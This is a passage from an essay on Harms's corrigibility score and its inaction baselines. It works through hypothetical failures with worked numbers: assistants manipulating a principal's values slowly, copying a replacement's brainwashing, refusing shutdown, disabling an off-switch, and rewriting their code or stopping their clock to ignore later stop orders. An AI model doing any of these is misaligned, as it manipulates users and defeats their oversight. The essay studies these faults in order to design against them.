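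Steven Byrnes (2026), who is looking for ways to give safe motives to AI modelled on the human brain, thinks Harms understated the problem with the comparison. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he objects that even true information can change what a person wants. If the objection holds, Alice's assistant could lower its score by telling her that a burger has 900 calories rather than 300. Byrnes argues more broadly that nobody has found a principled line between advising people and manipulating them.

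In the comments on Byrnes's post, Harms replied that he does worry about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. But the factor concerns only terminal values, meaning what a person wants for its own sake, so the agent can still change the person's plans. An AI could change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

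To explain the distinction, Harms divided the planning part of the mind into a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that judges how desirable different outcomes are. In his example, he had planned to drive home from work through a small town, but took a detour through the country when he found out that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his route without changing his values.

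Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that his objection might be overstated. It was overstated as a claim about all true information. The calorie count may change what Alice orders, but it does so because she already cares about her health.

Harms's reply still leaves a serious restriction in place. Even if the stories about pigs were all true and Alice was glad to hear them, the agent would lose score by telling them if they changed what she cared about. Harms made an exception for stories that counteract some other pressure and bring a person closer to the do-nothing baseline. This exception is limited, because the baseline already includes pressures that would have reached Alice anyway, so the agent could counteract only pressures that depend on its own activity. For instance, if the agent saved her an hour a day and she spent it watching videos that made her indifferent to animals,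 it could tell her stories that counteract the videos.

Values can also be hard to tell apart from plans in practice. If Alice hears about the pigs and stops buying bacon, she may have started to care about pigs, or she may always have cared but not known how farmers kept them. The penalty should apply only in the first case, but her shopping is the same in both. Byrnes had a related worry about his own work, saying the distinction was too complex and abstract for him to know how to build it into the motives of a brain-like AI.

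### The replacement that brainwashes

All these objections assume that the do-nothing baseline at least describes values free of AI influence. Harms realised that over a long period it might not. His score for longer periods is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \text{empowerment}_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V_t \mid \pi),\, P(V_t \mid \pi_0)\big),$$

where $V_t$ stands for the principal's values at time $t$ and $T$ is the number of moments. At each moment, the agent compares her values with those she would have by then if it had done nothing all along. The trouble arises as follows:

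1. Suppose the agent follows the do-nothing policy. Harms adds that this happens "by magic", so the agent needn't be broken and its makers needn't have intended it to be useless.
2. Alice wanted a working assistant, so she switches this one off and gets another that does act.
3. Over the years, the replacement changes her values, whether deliberately or as a side effect of something else.
4. The changes are part of how her values would have developed if the original agent had done nothing. They therefore belong in $P(V_t \mid \pi_0)$.
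5. In reality, the original agent works and Alice keeps it. Its similarity factor is highest if her values end up where the replacement would have taken them, so it gains by making the same change itself.

Harms gives no figures for this, but an invented case shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose Alice has one of two value functions, A or B. If the real agent behaves honestly, she has A with probability 0.9. Under the do-nothing policy, the replacement brings this down to 0.2. For the honest agent,

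$$D = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15,$$

and the similarity is about 0.32. The table compares three policies that all produce 10 units of empowerment.

| What the agent does | Probability of A | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves honestly | 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Moves Alice about halfway | 0.5 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Copies the replacement's whole change | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

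Honesty scores higher than copying only if it produces over 3.1 times as much empowerment. There is little reason to expect so large a difference, since changing Alice's values needn't reduce her measured power. The agent also gains from changing her values only partway, which might be harder to notice.

The threshold depends on the similarity function. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence raises it from 3.1 to 3.9, while using $e^{-D/10}$ as the similarity function would lower it to about 1.1. No choice of this kind removes the incentive, because copying the change always gives a similarity of 1 and honesty always gives less.

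An agent might reasonably doubt that its replacement would manipulate anyone. Suppose it puts the chance of manipulation at 50%, and expects an honest replacement to leave Alice's chance of having A at 0.9. The baseline probability of A is then 0.55, and the honest agent's similarity is 0.75. The honest agent now needs about 1.3 times the empowerment. If the chance of a manipulative replacement is only 10%, it needs about 2% more. The danger therefore depends heavily on what the agent expects from other AI systems.

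Harms noticed that those expectations can be self-reinforcing. If the real agent is inclined to copy the brainwashing, this is evidence that other AIs would brainwash people too, which makes brainwashing more likely in the baseline. For example, the replacement might use the same score and do whatever the real agent does. If both are honest, Alice has A with probability 0.9 in either history, and if both lower that probability to 0.2, it is again the same in either history. The similarity is 1 in both cases, so the factor gives the agent no reason to prefer honesty, even though it is meant to discourage brainwashing.

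Other methods that compare the agent with a permanent do-nothing policy have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts reward would give value function A a weight of only 0.2, although Alice would hold A with probability 0.9 if the agent were honest. Their strict constraint would be worse, because it would require the agent to reproduce everything the replacement would have done to her values.

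### What "the agent does nothing" leaves out

The do-nothing baseline depends on how people would react to an assistant that never responds, so it is less simple than it looks. The policy specifies all of the agent's actions but nobody else's. In the first hour, Alice might restart her phone. Within a month she would probably have a different assistant, and within ten years the company that made the silent one could have gone bankrupt and left the market to a less scrupulous rival. Her values after those ten years depend on all of this, so the agent has to predict the whole alternative history from its own model of the world, and its score depends on that prediction.

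The reader who raised the problem of outside manipulators also asked Harms what $P(V \mid \pi_0)$ would be, given everything that would follow if such an AI did nothing. Harms's descriptions of this baseline differ. In the formula, the agent exists but takes no action, while in a later comment he described the baseline as the situation in which the agent doesn't exist. In that case, Alice might have chosen a different assistant from the start or never thought of using one.

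A designer could rule out the replacement by specifying that Alice keeps the silent assistant forever. The agent would then have to predict the values of someone who spends decades with a machine that does nothing, and that person might be rather unlike Alice. The designer could instead remove all AI from the alternative history, but a world without AI would differ from ours in many other ways that affect what people want. This baseline would also make the agent resist changes in Alice's values that came from other people's use of AI, including any she welcomed.

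The designer could instead allow a replacement but assume that it never manipulates her. That would give the right answer in the case of A and B, since the baseline would stay at 0.9. But the designer would first have to define manipulation, and Harms introduced the comparison with doing nothing because he had no good definition of it. He preferred to shorten how long the agent does nothing, perhaps to a single moment, so that nobody would have time to replace it.

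## Comparing with an agent that does nothing for one moment

If Alice's assistant stopped working for a minute, she might not notice, and she wouldn't replace it, so no other AI would arrive to change her values. At the end of his 2024 mathematical write-up, Harms suggested a baseline policy that differs from the agent's real policy only at the present moment. He gave the idea only part of a sentence there and explained it more fully in his reply to the reader who had raised the problem of outside manipulators, but he never wrote out a formula.

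### The quantum coin

In that reply, Harms imagines an agent that tosses a quantum coin every minute. The coin has a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of making the agent take no action for that minute, and otherwise the agent behaves normally. The baseline is the agent's best guess at what its principal would value if the coin had just frozen the agent. Harms expects this to be roughly what the principal already values when the agent isn't doing anything to them.

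Such an agent would have to run for over a hundred trillion times the age of the universe before it could expect to freeze once, so the coin makes no practical difference to how it works or how people treat it. The coin seems to be there to give the freeze a random quantum cause, which isn't evidence that the agent has broken down or that every similar AI has stopped too. Without the coin, an agent that imagines itself doing nothing might suppose either of these, and that would change its forecast of Alice's values.

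One way to write the proposal is to let $\pi_{-t}$ be the policy that matches $\pi$ everywhere except at time $t$, when the agent does nothing. The similarity factor becomes

$$\text{sim}\big(P(V_t \mid \pi),\, P(V_t \mid \pi_{-t})\big),$$

where $V_t$ stands for the principal's values just after the agent has acted or frozen. Everything the agent did before time $t$ is the same in both histories.

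Take again the case in which Alice has value function A with probability 0.9 if the agent is honest, and 0.2 if a replacement manipulates her. Nobody installs a replacement during a one-minute freeze, so the baseline probability stays at 0.9 and the honest agent has a similarity of 1. For an agent that suddenly brings the probability down to 0.2,

$$D = 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36,$$

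and the similarity is about 0.26. If every policy produces 10 units of empowerment, the scores are:

| What the agent does | Permanent do-nothing baseline | One-moment baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves honestly | 3.2 | 10 |
| Moves Alice to 0.5 in one step | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Moves Alice to 0.2 in one step | 10 | 2.6 |

The agent no longer gains by copying what another AI would have done. It would need 3.9 times as much empowerment as honesty produces to make the whole change worthwhile.

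The table changes the baseline only for similarity. Harms suggested changing it in his measures generally, but if it changed for empowerment, servants whom the agent trained last year would stop counting towards its score, because they stay obedient whether or not the agent freezes now. An agent scored over many minutes could then gain by building a household that falls apart whenever the agent stops working, because preventing the collapse would count as empowerment every minute. It seems safer to leave the baseline for empowerment unchanged.

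### Walls and guards

Under the permanent baseline, an assistant that blocked the burger chain's adverts lost 29% of its score. Harms thought an agent with the one-moment baseline could protect its principal properly, for instance by building a secure fortress on request. The assistant lays a few bricks in any one minute. If it did nothing for that minute, the wall would be slightly shorter and Alice would want the same things as before. The similarity is therefore close to 1, and the assistant gains by obeying her.

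After ten years in the fortress, Alice's values may be very different from the ones the manipulators would have given her. Harms accepts this, and the assistant incurs no penalty for it because no single comparison covers all ten years.

The example works partly because walls stay up when their builder freezes. Suppose the assistant instead protects Alice by deleting messages from a manipulator so persuasive that one message would cut her probability of A from 0.9 to 0.2. If the assistant froze in the minute a message arrived, she would read it, so the baseline for that minute is 0.2, and deleting the message has a similarity of only 0.32. The assistant loses by protecting her, just as the honest agent lost when the baseline contained a manipulative replacement. Few real messages work that fast, and a shorter freeze would make the problem rarer still, but a designer can't rely on every threat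 being slow.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe the same fault in a different setting in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If an AI driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. A driver that compares its actions with doing nothing is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. For Alice's assistant, the better default would be to keep deleting the manipulator's messages, and the designer would have to specify who counts as a manipulator.

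### What the older baseline repaired

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase that stands in the shortest path to a goal. Their agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far $s_{t+1}$ departs from $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal.

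With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with how it was at the beginning. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. If the customer ate the sushi, the starting state would become unreachable, so under two of the three measures of distance the agent took the sushi off the belt, which they call interference.

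The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It gives the agent no reason to take the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

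Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this. At each step, the agent compares acting with not acting at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to break it. Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|,$$

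where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much reward the agent could still collect on some other goal $i$ after taking the action. The researchers used thirty randomly generated goals. In five grid worlds, the agent with a starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet, and the agent with an inaction baseline put the vase back. The agent with a stepwise baseline did neither.

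The same faults appear when the baseline concerns values. Interference resembles lock-in, and offsetting resembles brainwashing Alice into unlearning her philosophy course. The permanent baseline rewarded this brainwashing, but the one-moment baseline penalizes it. The next comparison starts from Alice's values after the course, which raised her probability of caring deeply about animals to 0.6. A sudden return to 0.1 has a similarity of 0.58, so the agent loses 42% by undoing what it taught her.

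Some reversals are welcome, though. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. Similarly, if the assistant had accidentally made Alice indifferent to other people, the one-moment baseline would give it no reason to repair the damage unless she asked. Naiff and Goel are more worried about reversing old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. Alice, for example, might have left her job at a meat company by the time an assistant made her unlearn her philosophy.

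### Effects that arrive later

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. The vase is still whole on the step when the agent acts, and by the step when it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a direct comparison at each step therefore misses the damage.

An assistant could change Alice's values in the same way by signing her up for a year of daily messages praising burgers. Signing her up doesn't immediately change what she wants. Once the messages start, they arrive whether or not the assistant freezes, so every comparison gives a similarity of 1.

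Comparing her values a year later doesn't help. If the assistant does nothing for a minute and then returns to its real policy, it signs her up a minute late, and she ends the year with almost the same values.

Turner and colleagues calculated how misleading this comparison can be for an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only other goal gives 1 for each step the agent stays on, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is exactly 1. With their value of 0.996 for $\gamma$, staying on is worth 250 and being shut down is worth nothing, so the penalty is 250 times too small.

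The solution was to compare two simulations, called rollouts, in which the agent does nothing further. One starts after the action and the other after the pause. If the action is disabling the off-switch, the agent stays on in the first simulation and shuts down in the second, so the comparison shows the full effect of disabling it. An agent using rollouts left the off-switch alone, while a version that compared single steps disabled it.

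Rollouts would also detect the effect of the burger messages, which arrive if the assistant signs Alice up and then does nothing, but not if it freezes and then does nothing. If the messages lower her probability of A from 0.9 to 0.2 by the end of the year, the similarity at that point is 0.26.

But the assistant in each rollout never responds again, so Alice will soon replace it. If the simulations run for ten years, a manipulative replacement could bring her to 0.2 in both. The agent then has no reason to copy the replacement, which is an improvement on the permanent baseline, but the comparison also misses the agent's own manipulation because both histories end in the same place. A rollout therefore has to last long enough for the messages to take effect but end before a replacement can do much. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff by averaging over all future steps and giving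 later ones less weight, though someone still has to choose how fast the weight falls.

An agent can also delegate to a subagent, a second agent that it builds. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline. Once the subagent is running, the first agent can do nothing forever, which never differs from the baseline. Rollouts from the moment it builds the subagent would count any harm it could foresee, but the measure would have no other protection against what the subagent does.

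According to the same post, a subagent makes no difference under the permanent inaction baseline, provided the measure isn't about the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel explain that a measure of the first agent's abilities can miss what the subagent can do. The similarity factor meets the condition because it concerns Alice's values. The permanent baseline therefore handles subagents better than the one-moment baseline, since it counts a subagent's influence on Alice for as long as it lasts.

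### Seventy small steps

The assistant can build the fortress because no comparison covers ten years, and it can manipulate Alice slowly for the same reason. Harms didn't work this case out. The calculation below extends his proposal and rests on these assumptions:

- Each baseline starts from the state that the agent's earlier actions produced. This follows from letting the policy depart only at the present moment.
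- The agent compares Alice's values immediately after each step, and a freeze prevents only that step's change.
- The similarity function is $e^{-D}$, as in Harms's example.

Suppose the assistant lowers the probability of A by 0.01 a day. On the first day it goes from 0.9 to 0.89, and the similarity is 0.9995. The next day's baseline is 0.89, so the first day's change no longer counts against the assistant. After seventy days, Alice's probability of A is 0.2, but the similarity has never fallen below 0.999. The product of all seventy similarities is 0.98, compared with a similarity of 0.26 when the same change was made in one step.

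Slow change is cheap because the KL divergence shrinks faster than the change does. For a small shift $\delta$ from probability $p$,

$$D \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If each step is half as large, its penalty is a quarter as large, but there are twice as many steps, so the total penalty halves. If the assistant spread the change over a year in one-minute steps, the product would be above 0.99999.

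Harms's score for longer periods averages over moments instead of multiplying, so it penalizes slow manipulation even less. With 10 units of empowerment each day, the slow manipulator averages 9.997 and the honest agent 10. The factor itself therefore doesn't reward slow manipulation, but an extra 0.03% of empowerment would be enough to make it worthwhile.

A gain of that size could easily be available. Queen Alice's broccoli treatment raised empowerment by 40%. If the agent gave her the treatment in eighty small doses, the agent would lose only about 2% through similarity, even with all eighty similarities multiplied together. The one-moment baseline removes the agent's reason to copy another AI's brainwashing, but it hardly discourages brainwashing that benefits the agent in some other way. Slow change also seems the more realistic danger, since few people change their values overnight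 and an assistant that talks to someone every day has plenty of time.

### Charging for slow change

Turner and colleagues' penalty avoids this weakness because it adds up absolute differences. Seventy shifts of 0.01 give a penalty of 0.7, the same as one shift of 0.7. A designer could borrow the idea by setting each day's similarity to 1 minus the size of the shift and multiplying the results. The slow manipulator would then get about 0.49 and the sudden one 0.30, and dividing the change more finely would hardly raise the product.

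The drawback is that shifts in opposite directions never cancel. Suppose the assistant has ten ordinary conversations a day with Alice, and each shifts the probability by 0.001 one way or the other. These shifts add up to 3.65 over a year, about five times the manipulator's total, even if Alice ends the year exactly where she started.

Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that would let such nudges cancel. It charges each step only for the increase in distance from the baseline:

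$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) - d(s_t;\, s'_t).$$

In the sum of the discounted penalties, the middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. Seventy small steps therefore incur the same total penalty as one large one, provided the baseline doesn't move with the agent. With a new one-moment baseline each day, only the last day's 0.01 would remain. With the permanent do-nothing baseline, the total would cover the whole change, but the comparison would again include the manipulative replacement, and the agent could reduce its total penalty by making Alice unlearn her philosophy.

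Harms suggested a different approach that might help, a smoothed penalty for manipulation. The agent would mainly empower its present principal but would also care about not manipulating past and future ones. He called his hopes for this wishful thinking and gave no formula, so its effect on slow change depends on how someone fills in the details.

On one reading, the agent looks at how today's action affects what Alice will want tomorrow and next month. This would catch the burger messages but not the slow manipulator, because each day's action still moves her by only 0.01.

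On another reading, the agent compares Alice as she is today with how she would be if the agent had been idle for some recent period. If that period is a week, the slow manipulator's similarity is about 0.98 after the first seven days. If it is seventy days, the similarity falls to 0.26 by the end, as low as for the sudden change. But seventy days is long enough for Alice to get another assistant, which the one-moment baseline was meant to prevent.

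Naiff and Goel consider a similar compromise for side effects, in which the agent compares its behaviour over a period with doing nothing for that period. They warn that this brings back offsetting within the period and misses harm that arrives later, but they think short-term offsetting may be acceptable or even useful, as with the door. For Alice, a one-week period would give the assistant a reason to undo this week's philosophy lesson but not last year's. A manipulator could also get around any fixed period by working slowly. If it spread the same change over ten years, a seventy-day comparison would show a shift of just over 0.01, with a similarity above 0.999.

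All these versions assume that the agent knows which moment is the present. Harms doubted that a real machine would know this automatically, since it has to work out the time from clocks and memories.

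## Weighting by the agent's beliefs about the current time

Harms used this uncertainty about the time to decide which of a person's past, present and future selves an agent should serve. His 2024 score weighted them all equally. That causes trouble whenever Alice changes her mind, so he proposed giving most of the weight to the moment the agent believes it is in. An agent with these weights takes new orders more readily, but it may also try to stop its principal from giving new orders tomorrow.

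### An equal say for every moment

Harms's score for longer periods is an average that weights every moment equally. Suppose the principal asks for paperclips on the first day. If turning everything within reach into paperclips is the best way to empower the principal who gave that order, the agent will always be inclined to make paperclips. If she later says she has changed her mind, the agent will give that some weight too, but the first order will keep its full weight in the average.

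Harms wasn't sure whether this was an advantage or a drawback. If Alice orders an agent to make the world good and a brain tumour later changes her character, the sick Alice can't cancel the order. But people usually change their minds for more ordinary reasons, and an agent whose first instructions they can't change isn't corrigible.

Shutting down is a problem too, because an agent that has shut down can't obey anyone. Suppose the assistant expects to serve Alice for 100 days, and on the first day she tells it to shut down for good. Obeying is worth 1 to Alice on that day and nothing on the other 99, while refusing is worth nothing on the first day and 0.5 on each of the others. Obeying then averages 0.01 per day and refusing averages 0.495. Alice can't change this by promising that she will never need the assistant again, because under Harms's measure of power, each later Alice might want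 anything at all. For the same reason, the agent might refuse to spend money that a later Alice could conceivably want.

The post *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, which Harms reviewed in draft, gives an example of the same inertia. An agent asks a person every day for a year which fruit to buy. For 364 days she says apples. Then the price of apples rises sharply and she says oranges. If the agent permanently gives every order equal weight, she has to ask for oranges another 364 times before it buys them. Old orders accumulate in much the same way in Harms's average, although it gives an order more weight on a day when more depends on it.

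### Why the latest order should win

It seems obvious that the agent should buy oranges, but it is hard to say why. One possible reason is that people usually know more today than they did yesterday. But they will probably know still more tomorrow, so an agent that reasoned this way could ignore today's order in favour of one it expects later. In law, a new statute repeals an old one that contradicts it. One justification is that the legislature knew about the old statute and meant to replace it, but that doesn't obviously apply to a person who has forgotten what she said on Monday.

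*Why should corrigible agents favor the present* tentatively concludes that corrigibility doesn't require an agent to favour the present as such. Every agent responds with some delay, if only because sound takes time to travel, and a delay of a millisecond makes no difference. But the principal must still be able to correct the agent, so when two orders conflict, the agent must eventually follow the later one. An agent that took billions of years to respond would fail this requirement.

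A related post, *A structural similarity between two open corrigibility*, treats one person at different times as a team of principals. It suggests that a corrigible agent would most naturally prioritize each new command over earlier ones, though an agent could instead prioritize what the person said 24 hours ago. If this is right, the priority of the present is a matter of degree, and it makes sense to look for a set of weights rather than a strict rule.

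### One table for every moment

To put more weight on the present, a designer has to say when the present is. That is awkward for a policy, which lists what the agent does in every situation on every day and so doesn't belong to any one moment. Harms gets round this as follows:

1. Split the policy into lookup tables, one for each action the agent will ever take. Each table gives an action for every input the agent might have at that point, including its memories.
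2. Require all the tables to be identical.
3. Let the agent estimate from its inputs which moment it is in.
4. Weight each moment's score by the probability that the agent is in that moment now.

Even with identical tables, the agent can act differently on different days. In Harms's example, the table could list "late" for when the agent can see what it did on Monday and "early" for when it can't, so the agent would say different things on Monday and Tuesday. But if two days look exactly the same to the agent, it must act the same way on both, or with the same probabilities if it acts at random. The tables can match only if the agent also has a fixed set of possible inputs and actions.

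Harms considers this weighting highly reasonable. His earlier version allowed a different table for each moment, as if the agent always knew its place in the causal graph.

He didn't write out the weighted score, but it would presumably be

$$\sum_t P(t \mid o)\; \text{empowerment}_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}_t(\pi),$$

where $o$ is everything the agent can currently observe or remember, $P(t \mid o)$ is its probability that the time is $t$, and $\text{sim}_t$ is the similarity factor for that moment. If the agent has no idea what time it is, this is the old average. If it is certain, only one moment counts. Harms adds that each time step contains two actions by the agent, one before the principal acts and one after, so the agent may also have to work out which of the two it is taking.

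### Monday's order and Tuesday's

Suppose Alice asks her assistant on Monday to organise a large party and tells it on Tuesday to stop. Continuing is worth 1 to Monday's Alice and 0 to Tuesday's. Stopping is worth 0 to Monday's Alice and 0.8 to Tuesday's, less than 1 because the assistant has already paid some deposits. These invented figures stand for each day's empowerment multiplied by similarity.

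| What the assistant believes | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both days equal weight | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% sure it is Tuesday | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 90% sure it is Monday | 0.9 | 0.08 |

With equal weights, the assistant carries on with the party because Monday's Alice had slightly more at stake. With Harms's weights, it stops once it is more than about 56% sure that it is Tuesday. Harms's weights also favor obeying an order to shut down. If the assistant assigns 90% probability to today and spreads the rest over the other 99 days, obeying scores 0.9 and refusing scores 0.05.

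*Why should corrigible agents favor the present* points out that an agent that gave all the weight to the principal at this instant would do nothing, because every order it hears was given in the past. Harms's model reduces this problem by placing the principal's action and the agent's response in the same time step. If a step lasts a day, an agent that is sure it is Tuesday can still obey an order Alice gives that day.

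It is less clear what that agent does if Alice says nothing on Tuesday. If she is awake and would have spoken up had she wanted the party cancelled, her silence is evidence that she doesn't want that, and the assistant gives her power by continuing when she is silent and stopping when she objects. If she sleeps all day, nothing she does depends on what she wants, so her measured power for that day is zero whatever the assistant does, and it has no reason to continue Monday's work. Even a small weight on Monday would determine its choice, since Tuesday's part of the score is the same either way.

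This gives some support to Harms's suggestion of smoothing the weights over nearby moments, though he suggested it because he hoped it might lead the agent to check with its principal before acting.

### Serving Monday's principal forever

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the weighting. Suppose the assistant foresees on Monday that Alice will tell it to stop on Tuesday. Continuing is worth 0.9 under Monday's weights and stopping only 0.08, so the assistant gains by making sure that Tuesday's order has no effect. It could do this by rewriting its own code to serve Monday's Alice from then on.

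A commenter on Harms's mathematical write-up objected that an agent that cares only about the current time step has a reason to modify itself so that it keeps caring about that same step in future. Equal weights don't create this particular conflict, because the agent pursues the same average on Monday and on Tuesday.

Harms first replied that, intuitively, a corrigible agent would tell its principal that tomorrow it will serve tomorrow's version of her rather than today's, and ask whether she wants to fix that. If she already knew, it would leave things as they were, since she could change them herself.

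He then noted that in the mathematics, the outcome that today's principal can affect by giving orders includes the agent's future behaviour. He thinks the agent will modify itself to serve today's Alice above all later ones if her words convey that she wants this, but not if they convey that she wants it to keep listening to her. This sounds reassuring, since most people who plan a party would like to be able to call it off.

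But the agent interprets Alice's order using $Q$, the fixed distribution over possible value functions, and not what it knows about Alice. Harms conceded that there is a problem if nearly everyone in $Q$ who would say "make paperclips" values only paperclips. To see how this could happen with the party, divide the possible Alices who would order one into two groups, the single-minded, who want it whatever they say later, and the flexible, who want it unless they change their minds:

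| What the assistant does | Worth to the single-minded | Worth to the flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies itself to ignore later orders | 1 | 0.2 |
| Keeps listening | 0.7 | 1 |

If we leave out the subtracted term in Harms's measure, which has its own serious flaw, the assistant does better by modifying itself when more than about 73% of these possible Alices are single-minded. The real Alice is very unlikely to be single-minded, but $Q$ gives simpler values more weight, and wanting a party is simpler than wanting a party unless one changes one's mind. Alice could protect herself by ending every order with a request to keep listening, if she knew she had to.

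The commenter accepted the reply but still worried that a competitive AI with only short-term preferences would be difficult to train. The commenter also asked about a harder case, in which the principal gives the agent a task and then, while it is working, tells it to shut down. The agent must not prevent her from giving the second order, even though it could carry out the first one better if she never did. Harms answered that he was writing a response, which was turning into "a long thing full of math" and might become its own post.

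I think a weaker form of the objection survives. Harms has shown that a principal can get a responsive agent by asking for one clearly enough, but the weights themselves were supposed to make the agent responsive, and they fail to do so on Monday.

### When the clock is wrong

An agent that estimates the time from evidence can be wrong about it. Suppose Alice's assistant breaks down on Tuesday morning, and an engineer restores it from Monday's backup without resetting the clock. The assistant might then be 90% sure that it is Monday and carry on with the party even after Alice tells it to stop.

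Alice's order to stop gives some protection against this. An assistant that remembers her asking for a party can take the order as a sign that time has passed, because people rarely contradict themselves within an hour. If it has lost that memory as well, it may have little evidence that time has passed.

Deliberate interference is more worrying than a breakdown. Someone who can set the assistant's clock and edit its memory can choose which of Alice's selves it serves. They could look through her past orders for one that suits them and convince the assistant that it is still the day she gave it, without having to impersonate her or persuade her of anything.

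The assistant could do the same to itself. On Monday, when it wants the party to go ahead, it could stop its own clock and delete anything that would reveal the date. On Tuesday it would still believe it was Monday, so the weights would still favor what it wanted on Monday. This has the same effect as the self-modification the commenter described, but without changing the code that defines the assistant's goals. A designer would therefore have to protect the clock and the memory as carefully as that code.

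Defining the present as the moment of the latest order the agent has heard would avoid relying on the calendar and would handle the stopped clock. But the agent would still need a way to tell when Alice had spoken, because an intruder could play it an old recording of her voice.

### Whose values count and how far ahead the agent plans

Harms describes his agent as more "myopic" the surer it is of the time. The agent can still plan for the distant future, unlike a myopic agent in the usual machine learning sense, which ignores everything after the current step. The weights decide which of Alice's selves it serves, and those selves can care about any period. In his model, the outcome covers all of time, because people have wishes about the distant future and even about the past. If Alice asks on Tuesday for an oak wood that her great-grandchildren can walk in, an assistant that is certain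 it is Tuesday will plan a century ahead.

Such an agent can therefore have long-term reasons to change people. Suppose Alice asks in January to be fit by December. The most likely obstacle is Alice herself in June, when she is tired of eating salads. The similarity factor should deter the assistant from changing her to remove this obstacle. However, Harms's weights apply to similarity as well as empowerment, so they reduce the penalty for changing her.

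For example, suppose there are two days, each with an empowerment of 10, and the assistant changes what Alice will want tomorrow so much that tomorrow's similarity falls to 0.26.

| Weight on today | Score if it leaves her alone | Score if it changes her | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6.3 | 37% |
| 90% | 10 | 9.3 | 7% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

An assistant that is certain of the time incurs no penalty for manipulating tomorrow's Alice. The weighting stops it from following outdated orders, but also removes most of the protection for the future Alice who will give the next ones. Harms may have suggested the smoothed penalty to deal with this. A designer could make it work by weighting empowerment towards the present and similarity more evenly over time, but would then have to choose a second set of weights, which the agent's beliefs about the time don't supply.

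Harms didn't want the agent to manipulate tomorrow's principal on its own initiative. He imagines a Monday version of himself who would like his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but who doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. The corrigible agent, he says, should follow his Monday self's instructions and not act on the wish, even if the distrust is unjustified. He accepts that the agent can follow an explicit command to give him certain values later, so today's principal can have tomorrow's principal changed without tomorrow's principal having a say.

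### How short horizons help and fail

A designer who is worried about long plans can shorten the agent's horizon, meaning the number of future steps it takes into account. At the extreme, the agent maximises only

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

the person's reward for the current step. Carroll and colleagues call this the myopic reward. An agent trained this way has nothing to gain from what Alice will want next week, because next week isn't in its score.

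Researchers had disagreed about whether this helps. Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping systems short-sighted. Others had found examples in which an agent that looks only one step ahead still gains by influencing people, and one researcher had suggested that a longer horizon could remove some reasons for influence. Carroll and colleagues explain that all of them can be right, because changing the horizon has three effects.

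Training an agent on single conversations changes what it is able to do. If it takes twenty conversations to talk Alice out of her diet, the agent can't carry out that plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan works. It also can't learn welcome kinds of influence that can take just as long, such as teaching somebody a difficult idea.

The length of the horizon also affects whether the system gains by influencing someone. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one, because he dislikes it. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system gains 100 points for each further one. It breaks even after two steps and has a net gain from the third, so with a horizon of one step it leaves him alone.

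Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after the agent has switched them to the second. Suppose the long-run average reward after switching is higher than the best the agent could achieve without switching. Then an agent that maximises the person's reward at each step will always have an incentive to switch them if its horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that the effects of the agent's actions are certain, which is never quite true with people. The result still shows why a one-off cost, such as Bob's initial annoyance, can't remove this incentive when the agent's horizon is long enough.

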